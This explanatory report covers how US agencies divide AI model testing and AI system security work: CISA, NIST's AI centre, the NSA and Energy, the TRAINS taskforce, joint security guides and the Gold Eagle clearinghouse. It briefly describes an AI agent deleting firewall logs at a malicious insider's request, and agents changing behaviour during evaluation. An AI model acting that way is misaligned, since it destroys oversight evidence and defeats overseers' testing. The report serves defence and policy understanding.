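# How Homeland Security works with NIST's AI Safety Institute, the NSA and the Energy Department on AI safety

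## The agencies and how their duties were divided

Several US departments share the work on AI safety, and no single agency is in charge. Four bodies do most of the work related to national security: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS); an AI testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body; the AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Department of Energy. President Joe Biden divided the duties among them in an executive order of October 2023 and a national security memorandum of October 2024. President Donald Trump has since rescinded both documents, but the four bodies still exist and still differ in what they can do.

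CISA defends the networks of civilian federal agencies, to which it issues binding directives, and helps the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and hospitals. Its ties to these operators matter because a warning about a new kind of attack does little good until it reaches them. The Energy Department has close ties to the energy sector, but none of the other three bodies works across all sectors as CISA does.

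The NIST centre measures what AI models can do and deals with the companies that build them. It began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Companies work with it by voluntary agreement. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not cover every company building frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

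The NSA collects foreign intelligence, so it has classified knowledge of what hostile states are attempting. Its AI centre serves "national security systems" (broadly, military, intelligence and classified government systems) and the defence industry.

Energy runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Few people outside Energy's own complex could judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, because an evaluator has to know the right answers, and many of those are "restricted data", a category of nuclear secret under the Atomic Energy Act.

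### Testing a model and securing a system

"AI safety" covers two jobs that call for different skills, and the division of duties follows the line between them.

The first is testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators try to find out how much the model would help someone break into a network or make a pathogen. They give it tasks, sometimes after fine-tuning it (training it a little further) to bring out abilities that ordinary use would not show. They need access to the model, usually through its developer, and an expert who understands the hazard.

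Securing an AI system means protecting it from attack. An intruder might steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), corrupt its training data, or trick a working system into revealing secrets. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center, defines the job on its page as "protecting SI systems from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing" (SI is the administration's new term for AI). To do this work, the defender needs access to whoever runs the system.

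Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and securing the systems they run on are separate jobs, because a model with no information about weapons may still run on a poorly defended server in a water plant. So AISI, the NSA and Energy took on most of the testing, while CISA and the NSA took on most of the security work, CISA for civilian agencies and infrastructure and the NSA for national security systems. The two jobs overlap in cybersecurity. If a test shows that a new model is good at finding software flaws, defenders need to know quickly which flaws to fix. CISA therefore depends on results from tests that other agencies run.

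### The division of 2023 and 2024

Biden's Executive Order 14110, published on 1 November 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, in coordination with Energy and DHS. NIST also had to set out procedures for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These procedures did not have to cover AI inside national security systems. Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for evaluating whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. Under the Defense Production Act, developers of the largest models, initially those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, had to report to Commerce on their training runs, the protection of their weights and their red-team results.

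The order gave DHS 180 days to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to handling AI risks, into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. Agencies that oversee particular sectors had to send DHS an assessment of AI risks every year, coordinating with CISA on risks that cut across sectors. DHS also led the government's study of how AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it had to set up an AI Safety and Security Board of outside and government experts to advise on AI in infrastructure. DHS and the Defense Department each had to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Defense covered national security systems and DHS covered the rest, the same division that separates the NSA's defensive work from CISA's.

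The order did not specify which agency would test which models for which risks. A year later, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) assigned those duties. It made AISI the government's primary contact with developers and the lead for voluntary, unclassified tests before a model's release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning what a model might do on its own. AISI had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer.

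Biden assigned classified testing to other agencies. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, also had 120 days to develop nuclear and radiological tests, and was then to finish its initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Biden named no single lead agency for classified testing of chemical and biological risks. Energy, DHS and AISI had 210 days to draw up a joint roadmap for it. Energy would set up a pilot project with facilities for the tests, and DHS would supply threat information and help interpret the results.

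The table combines the two documents.

| Risk area | Who led | Who assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AISI (unclassified tests); NSA (classified tests) | Relevant agencies as appropriate (unclassified tests); AISI (classified tests) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy, mainly through the NNSA | AISI and NSA |
| Chemical and biological | AISI (unclassified tests); Energy, DHS and AISI jointly (roadmap for classified tests); DHS (2023 study of misuse) | Defense and other agencies (roadmap); Energy and the White House science office (study) |
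| Critical infrastructure | DHS (guidelines for operators); sector agencies (yearly risk assessments) | Commerce and sector agencies (guidelines); CISA (assessments) |

DHS had leading roles in studying misuse and in turning others' findings into advice for operators, but it did not have sole charge of any model testing. The testing section of the memorandum gave CISA only one duty of its own, which was to continue applying AISI's guidance to infrastructure.

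The rules on sharing results were also uneven. Any agency that tested an AI system had 30 days to pass its findings to AISI. AISI had to share its findings with other agencies "as appropriate", and Biden set no deadline for getting them to CISA. CISA, whose job is to warn operators, might have wanted firmer terms. The TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency testing group that AISI has chaired since November 2024, gave the agencies another way to share findings.

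### From safety to security, 2025

Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The 2024 memorandum stayed in force for another sixteen months, so the division of testing duties remained in place without the order it was based on.

DHS lost the most when Order 14110 ended, because the operator guidelines, the yearly risk assessments and the weapons study had all rested on it. The AI Safety and Security Board also lost its presidential mandate, and DHS lost its formal channel for expert advice on AI in infrastructure. The memorandum's single sentence on CISA was weakened too, because it defined the agency's responsibilities by reference to Order 14110 and an April 2024 memorandum on infrastructure security, which was separate from the order.

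In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described an early draft press release that renamed the institute but left its responsibilities largely the same. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which omitted "safety". NIST (2025) presented CAISI as industry's primary contact in government for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI.

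The remade centre's remit is narrower in some areas and wider in others, judging by the duties listed on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre still leads unclassified evaluations, but focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The 2024 memorandum also listed system autonomy and, where appropriate, risks to civil rights and privacy. The new list mentions neither, although the words "such as" suggest that it is not exhaustive. The centre now also assesses foreign AI systems, including checking them for hidden backdoors, and represents the US abroad in opposing what NIST considers burdensome regulation of American technology.

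The centre must still coordinate with DHS, along with Defense, Energy, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, in developing evaluation methods and carrying out evaluations. On paper, this gives DHS a broader role than it had in 2024, when its part in testing was limited to chemical and biological risks. But the requirement sets no timetable and doesn't entitle DHS to see any particular result.

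The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in federal policy during these years from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattack. That shift could favour CISA, a security agency, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DHS centre for sharing information about AI threats. However, the plan was a general programme, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* of June 2026 lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. The 2024 memorandum remained in force alongside the plan.

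### The 2026 memorandum

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance.

Energy, the NSA, Defense and the Director of National Intelligence have 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. One named threat is malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The partnerships can include shared threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. The four also have to start exchanges of data and models for national security work, and they help the White House plan secure computing facilities. Energy also has to work with "relevant agencies" and private companies to develop AI for national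 security missions through its Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme. The NSA, acting for Defense, writes standard testing methods with the Director of National Intelligence.

Trump does not name DHS in any of those five tasks, although the "relevant agencies" in the Genesis work could include it. He names DHS in a coordinating role in two other tasks. One is setting up a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on. The other is a joint strategy on baseline AI security practices that the NSA, Defense and the Director of National Intelligence will write.

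This may not mean much, because the memorandum covers AI that national security agencies themselves use, and CISA's responsibilities are mostly civilian. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days earlier, deals with civilian networks and infrastructure and does give CISA work.

Trump's memorandum gives NIST and its centre no duties, and he did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce. The 30-day rule for sharing results, AISI's formal standing as first contact for developers, and Energy's explicit lead on nuclear testing all ended with the 2024 text. The new public text has no equivalent for any of them, though a classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain more. Agencies must now "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with industry when practicable. This is much looser than a single point of contact, particularly now that the NSA and Energy have their own instructions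 to approach the same companies.

### New names in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in executive branch communications. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026), so the new term does not mean that a system exceeds human ability. CAISI became CAISSI and the NSA's centre became the Super Intelligence Security Center, but Giella (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026) found departments still using both the old and new terms for AI in December.

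The NIST centre's duties seem unchanged. Its mission sentence matches the one NIST used in June 2025, except for the centre's name and the change from "AI" to "SI". The longer list of duties also looks like older text with the same change of letters, since it still refers to the "Department of Defense" a year after Trump made "Department of War" its secondary title.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

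## How the TRAINS Taskforce tests AI models

The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) is a group of experts from several federal agencies who help NIST's centre test AI models. The centre signs the agreements with developers, receives the models and runs the evaluations. Experts from the other agencies can take part and comment. DHS and CISA have been members from the start, but there appears to be no public record of either making a specific contribution to a test.

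AISI chaired the taskforce and announced it on 20 November 2024 as a way to carry out Biden's national security memorandum. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; DHS, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency.

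The taskforce would cover nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, and cyber risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The last two were not on the list Biden had given AISI for its own unclassified tests. That list did include system autonomy, which NIST did not name for the taskforce, though it left room for "more".

NIST promised that taskforce members would develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models. NIST needs the other agencies for this work because a benchmark score alone doesn't show whether a model would help an attacker, and most of the people who can make that judgment work outside NIST.

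### One evaluation from start to finish

NIST has described most of the steps in general terms, though no public document seems to follow a single model through the whole process. The steps fit together as follows.

A developer first signs a voluntary agreement with the centre. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to do so, in August 2024. The agreements gave AISI access to new models and allowed for joint research on measuring and reducing the models' risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. This step is well documented, but the detailed terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much notice a developer must give before a release, or whether the centre may pass everything it learns to an agency such as CISA.

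The developer then gives testers access to the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, says developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps testers because a commercial model normally refuses to help plan an attack, and they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. NIST has not said which developers provide such versions, or whether testers receive the model's weights or only use it remotely.

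The next step is testing, which takes place in classified settings when the work requires it. There, evaluators can use secret questions or check answers against secret facts without exposing either. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. There is no public count of evaluations in classified settings.

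Evaluators from across government "may participate" at this stage, NIST wrote, and they "regularly provide feedback" through TRAINS. NIST did not say how often people from other agencies test a model themselves, or what their feedback covers. Agencies that comment on a test's design can change what the centre looks for, but if they see only the finished results, they can only help to interpret them. CISA would gain much more from commenting on the design, because it could ask for tests on the kinds of equipment its operators use.

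Finally, the developer hears the results and may change its product. The best public example is from September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI had found security problems in the two companies' AI systems, and that both companies had published accounts of the improvements they made as a result. Such changes are voluntary. There is no published procedure for passing a finding to CISA.

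### What DHS and CISA bring

Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported that members would help evaluate models in their own areas of expertise. CISA's areas are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, so it could tell the centre what operators' systems look like and which weaknesses would do the most damage. A test in which a model attacks a simulated water plant is more useful if the simulation resembles a real plant. The rest of DHS could share what it knows about people trying to obtain chemical or biological weapons, which is the role Biden gave it in classified testing.

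DHS and CISA could offer all of this, but NIST lists them as members without describing any work by either. It gives no more detail about the NSA or the NIH, so the omission does not show that DHS does less than they do.

The nearest thing to a public CISA position on model testing is a blog post from November 2024, the month the taskforce began. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Says Software TEVV Can Be Used for AI System Evaluation* summarises the post, in which two CISA officials, Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa, argued that AI red-teaming is one part of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). They also argued that agencies should treat TEVV for AI as a branch of the TEVV they already use for software. This approach suits securing an AI system, because many of the weaknesses are ordinary software weaknesses. It is less obviously useful for finding out whether a model can explain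 how to make a pathogen. The post concerned method and is not evidence that CISA took part in a test.

The security work of September 2025 was close to CISA's own field, but NIST credited the UK AI Security Institute as its partner and mentioned neither CISA nor TRAINS. Press releases can omit contributors, and CISA may have helped informally or on classified work. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for CISA's omission, though, because NIST was willing to name a foreign government body.

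### Energy's laboratories and the agreement with Commerce

Energy's part is much better documented. The Department of Energy (2024) named all ten laboratories in its copy of the taskforce announcement, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that design and engineer nuclear weapons.

Another of the ten, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), named its two representatives: Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before their release and work out whether people could use them for harm. Hodas hoped that studying the strengths and weaknesses of new AI would show which safeguards it needed. Both were describing plans in December 2024, a few weeks after the taskforce began.

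Energy also has a separate written agreement with Commerce. The last official signed it on 22 August 2024, three months before TRAINS existed. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) sets out who does what:

| Task | Energy | Commerce, through NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Leads, classified and unclassified | No stated role in running them |
| Chemical and biological tests | Performs, classified and unclassified | Leads unclassified tests |
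| Cyber, autonomy and loss-of-control tests | No stated role | Leads unclassified tests |
| Access to companies' models | Uses the access that Commerce negotiates | Negotiates for both departments |
| Computing facilities | Shares supercomputers and classified cloud systems where it can | Requests access |

("Loss of control" here means an AI system escaping the control of the people responsible for it.)

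Commerce negotiates for both departments, so a developer does not have to bargain with each separately. AISI announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI a week after the last signature. Under the arrangement, Energy intends to brief Commerce staff on classified results "as necessary and appropriate", and only if they have a security clearance and a need to know. The NIST centre that chairs TRAINS may therefore not see everything that Energy finds out about a model.

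The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which announced the agreement in October, singled out classified tests for chemical and biological risks as a priority. Biden had named no single agency to lead these tests.

The agreement creates no legal obligations. Each department pays its own costs, and either can withdraw with 30 days' notice. If they want to exchange a company's confidential information, their lawyers may have to negotiate a further agreement first.

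The 2024 agreement between Energy and Commerce may nevertheless have outlasted the more prominent documents around it. The two departments signed it under their own statutory powers and set it to run for five years, until August 2029. When Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026, Energy lost its presidential instruction to lead on testing AI models for nuclear risks, but the agreement still gave it that lead on paper. There is no public sign that either department has withdrawn. *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (Bennet, 2026) mentions the 2024 agreement when reporting a new one between NIST and Energy's Office of Science. The new agreement is about using AI to speed up science and manufacturing, and its announced subjects don't include model testing.

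DHS does not seem to have a published agreement of this kind with Commerce. Its role in model testing has depended more on the taskforce, whose public description contains far less detail about who does what.

### Growth by May 2026

The testing programme grew under Trump, despite doubts in late 2024 about whether AISI would survive. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI then had agreements with five developers, including the makers of the leading American models.

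CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased advanced models. TRAINS had also grown to include participants from "more than 10 agencies," according to a note NIST added to its original announcement that month.

NIST has not named the taskforce's new members or explained how it counts agencies, so the taskforce may have doubled in size or added only a few members. The founding members came from five departments, including Commerce, but counting CISA, the NSA and the other named offices separately gives a higher starting figure.

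A larger problem is that neither figure measures cooperation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines collaboration in *Government Performance Management* (2023) as joint activity meant to produce more public value than the agencies could produce separately. An agency can belong to TRAINS and attend its meetings without changing anything about a test, and the centre may have carried out most of its 40 evaluations alone. NIST did not break down the evaluations by risk area or participating agency, or say how many took place before release.

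Better evidence would come from the taskforce's work. GAO's *Best Practices and Leading Practices in Collaboration* includes an older list of good practices, among them agreeing on roles, pooling resources, and monitoring and reporting results. Energy and Commerce have agreed on their roles in writing. For TRAINS as a whole, it would help to know how many evaluations included staff from another agency, and whether their advice changed the tests or the conclusions. For CISA, the most useful figure would be the time between a worrying cyber result and a warning to the operators at risk. If CISA had received several such results and acted on them within days, that would be stronger evidence of the taskforce's value than ten more members.

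Some of this information has to stay secret, because a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. Publishing the number of evaluations CISA joined, or an example with the technical details removed, would be much safer.

### The taskforce since August 2026

There appears to be no public mention of TRAINS after August 2026. NIST's latest known statements about it date from May. When Reuters reported in October on the plan to move officials from the centre to the White House, it mentioned the centre's role in testing models before deployment but not the taskforce.

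TRAINS may still be meeting, since interagency groups often work without publicity and the centre had by then stopped publishing its research. But the centre is in a weak position to run a group of this size. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre also had no permanent director. One had lasted only days in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

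Other bodies have taken up related work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a separate classified review of models' cyber capabilities, in which the NSA has a central role. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. According to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in that project. If TRAINS has lapsed, the new force does not appear to offer CISA a seat to replace the one it had on the taskforce.

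## Joint guidance and shared warnings about vulnerabilities

CISA and the NSA have co-signed a series of guides to securing AI systems since 2024, including under Trump. This is probably the steadiest public cooperation between any two of the four bodies. NIST and the Energy Department signed none of the four main guides. Warnings about particular software flaws are shared separately, and in July 2026 the Trump administration announced a clearinghouse for them, which the Treasury Department manages.

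### How joint guidance works

One agency usually leads the work on a guide and publishes it. Others, often including foreign agencies, add their names and seals, which is called "co-sealing". Each agency can then send the guide to the organisations it works with, so a defence contractor that follows the NSA's advice gets the same guidance as a hospital that follows CISA's. The signers often call themselves collectively the "authoring agencies", so the list of names doesn't show who did most of the writing.

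Private companies don't have to follow any of this advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that infrastructure operators and others "are encouraged to review" the guide. A later guide includes a more explicit disclaimer that "All actions taken under this document are voluntary".

CISA's Binding Operational Directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, so it has to persuade private power companies and city water utilities to act.

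### The four main guides

The NSA's AI Security Center led the first guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in April 2024. The NSA (2024) wrote it for operators of national security systems and defence companies that use AI from an outside developer, but thought the advice would suit anyone running AI in a high-threat setting. According to MeriTalk, the guide stressed that AI systems are software and that organisations should therefore prefer systems that are "secure by design", meaning that the developer built in protections from the start. One aim, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), was to improve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which means keeping their information secret, preventing tampering and keeping them running.

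The NSA planned further guides on narrower subjects, and its centre led one on data in May 2025. Someone who can change a model's training data can change how the model behaves. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers bad data from suppliers, data that an attacker has deliberately "poisoned", and drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually becomes less like its training data. The guide recommends recording where data came from in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also recommends that organisations digitally sign the original data and that anyone who later changes the data sign the change. It suggests that buyers consider asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data.

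Small organisations may find that last recommendation hard to follow. A rural utility that buys access to a commercial model cannot inspect the training data, and it has little bargaining power with a large AI company.

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, wrote the third guide together in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the systems that run physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. The agencies advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because they can invent plausible but false information. They also recommend that a plant push data out to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in, so that an intruder who takes over the AI has no ready-made path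 to the machinery. Operators should also be able to return to manual control or conventional automation if the AI fails.

This guide is the closest of the four to CISA's work with infrastructure. BP, Cisco, several security companies and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it. The Energy Department is not listed as a signer or contributor, despite its ties to power companies, but it may have commented informally.

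The most recent of the four guides, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers AI agents, which take actions through other software with little supervision. Australia appears to have led the work, since the guide carries an Australian government copyright and the NSA (2026) described itself as joining its Australian counterpart. The NSA announced the guide on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

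The signers tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say a person should approve any high-impact action in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In one of the guide's examples, a company lets an agent install software patches and gives it permission to change files across its devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes logs that could have helped investigators. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, and so would following the guide's advice to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

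| Guide | Lead | Other US signers | Other foreign signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying AI systems (April 2024) | NSA | CISA, FBI | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK |
| AI data security (May 2025) | NSA | CISA, FBI | Australia, New Zealand, UK |
| Operational technology (December 2025) | CISA and Australia | NSA, FBI | Canada, Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand, UK |
| AI agents (spring 2026) | Australia | CISA, NSA | Canada, New Zealand, UK |

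The signers use NIST's work. The data guide takes its six stages of an AI system's life from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and refers readers to NIST standards for encrypting data and wiping old drives. The infrastructure and agent guides also refer readers to the framework.

The signers mostly defend networks or investigate attacks, and NIST does neither, so its absence from the signatures is not by itself a sign of poor relations. Its absence from the agent guide is more surprising, because the guide warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. CAISI was testing advanced models for the government at the time, and a guide for operators would have been a natural place to publish what it had learned about such problems, but the guide doesn't mention that testing.

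### How CISA builds on NIST's testing methods

*AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 CISA article by Spring and Bawa, shows more clearly how the agency works with NIST. It credits NIST with developing the wider approach to testing AI systems that includes red-teaming, and names two NIST programmes, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) and the GenAI Challenge.

Their case for testing AI much like other software rests partly on the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault depended on the order in which the machine carried out operations, so it appeared unpredictably and was hard to reproduce, as people often say of faults in AI models. The comparison is useful for deciding how thoroughly to test a system, but less so for repairing one. Engineers can correct a faulty sequence of operations once they find it, whereas a model's bad answer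 usually can't be traced to a particular line of code.

Spring and Bawa divide CISA's work into three parts. Before a model's release, CISA would help the TRAINS Taskforce build evaluation methods and benchmarks, and provide expertise in cybersecurity testing, mainly from its vulnerability management staff. Their description is more specific than anything NIST has published about CISA's role, but it was only a plan.

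Once an AI system is in use, CISA can test it for the organisation that runs it, for example by trying to break in. CISA has received requests for such tests on large language models. It relies less on other agencies for this work than for pre-release testing, because the operator can invite it in and nobody has to negotiate early access with the developer.

The third part is standards, which NIST develops after CISA tells it what is practical for people who defend real networks. CISA then builds on these standards in its own advice and security assessments. This arrangement could continue even if the taskforce stopped meeting. But standards take time to write, and they do little to warn operators about newly discovered flaws.

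### The June 2026 directive

Trump tried to speed up such warnings in Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CISA 30 days from 2 June to issue binding directives and other guidance. This guidance was meant to improve the defence of civilian federal systems, expand programmes that support AI-enabled defensive tools, and make security tools easier to get for agencies, states and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

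CISA moved quickly on the first purpose. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said on 4 June that a directive implementing the order would appear that week, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). He almost certainly meant Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on 10 June.

The directive requires civilian agencies to fix software flaws in order of risk. Executive Gov reported that agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, and that they have 180 days to meet the new deadlines. That period ends on 7 December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether they have complied. The directive does not bind federal contractors, but it may affect some private companies through their contracts. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that agencies must review their contracts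 to make sure that contractors running their systems can support compliance.

A patching deadline for federal agencies doesn't directly help a rural hospital. Trump wanted CISA to help such operators obtain AI tools, including some of the most capable models "where appropriate". A month earlier, CISA had co-signed advice to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks. The two positions are compatible if a hospital uses a model to look for flaws and has its staff fix them. But a small operator would probably need hands-on help to set that up safely, and a guide is a poor substitute for that help.

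### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Trump's order also gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily.

AI has made it much cheaper to search software for flaws, so several companies may scan the same widely used program, find the same flaw and each report it to the few people who maintain the code. The clearinghouse is meant to reduce this duplication by coordinating who scans what. It then checks that the flaws are real, helps decide which to fix first, and coordinates how patches are distributed.

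The administration announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described it as already operating, and the White House (2026) said it had begun to take in and prioritise flaws from across industries. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate them, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

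When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified which agency would oversee its daily operations, how sensitive data would be protected, or how the initiative would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage it, with contributions from CISA and the Defense Department. The August tool suggests that CISA does at least some of the technical work. Data protection matters because a list of unrepaired flaws in banks and power companies would be very useful to an attacker.

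The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead a project that covers every sector. It knows the banks well, and the administration sees the financial sector as likely to be among the main beneficiaries, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Water companies have no comparable relationship with the Treasury, but WaterISAC, their sector's organisation for sharing security information, has joined Gold Eagle. It promised to pass relevant findings to its members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. If similar groups in other sectors do the same, the choice of the Treasury may matter less.

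Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make them. The White House said the project relies on the government's "existing authorities and resources", so CISA has to support it without an obvious new source of staff or money. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the project could help organisations prioritise their patching. That help would be valuable to a utility with two IT staff and hundreds of flaws to fix.

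There appear to be no public figures for how many flaws Gold Eagle has confirmed or how many repairs have followed, and little public news of it since August. Its launch and the reporting tool do not yet show that operators receive better or faster warnings.

This part of Trump's order gives NIST no role, even though NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, one of the main public catalogues of software flaws. It doesn't mention the Energy Department either. Both could still contribute, but neither has the formal role that CISA and the NSA have.

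### The AI information-sharing centre

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had proposed another body for sharing warnings, an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Most ISACs serve one sector, as WaterISAC does, but this would be the first for a particular technology. DHS was to establish it with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. AI companies would probably use it to share information with each other and the government about threats such as AI-written phishing messages, malware that acts by itself and flaws in their own models. The government could then alert infrastructure operators.

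Progress was slow. In 2026, before becoming acting director, Andersen told reporters that agencies were reviewing a draft memo on the centre and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later. By July, the government had created another group that was partly parallel to the centre.

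The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote after the June order that the clearinghouse "mirrors" the AI-ISAC proposal, which it still described as a recommendation. It thought the two could be part of a lasting system for coordination between government and industry. Gold Eagle concentrates on finding and repairing software flaws, while the AI-ISAC would also cover attackers and their methods. Many reports would belong in both. For example, if an AI company discovered that criminals were using its model to exploit a flaw in hospital software, Gold Eagle would need details of the flaw and the AI-ISAC would need information about the criminals.

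Running both would therefore require clear rules on who reports what to whom, and the agencies do not seem to have published any. The choice between them also affects who is in charge, since DHS would lead the AI-ISAC but supports the Treasury in Gold Eagle. The NIST centre would help set up the AI-ISAC, which could give the centre a regular way to share its test results with infrastructure operators. The centre has no stated role in Gold Eagle.

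## The 2026 dispute over who reviews frontier models

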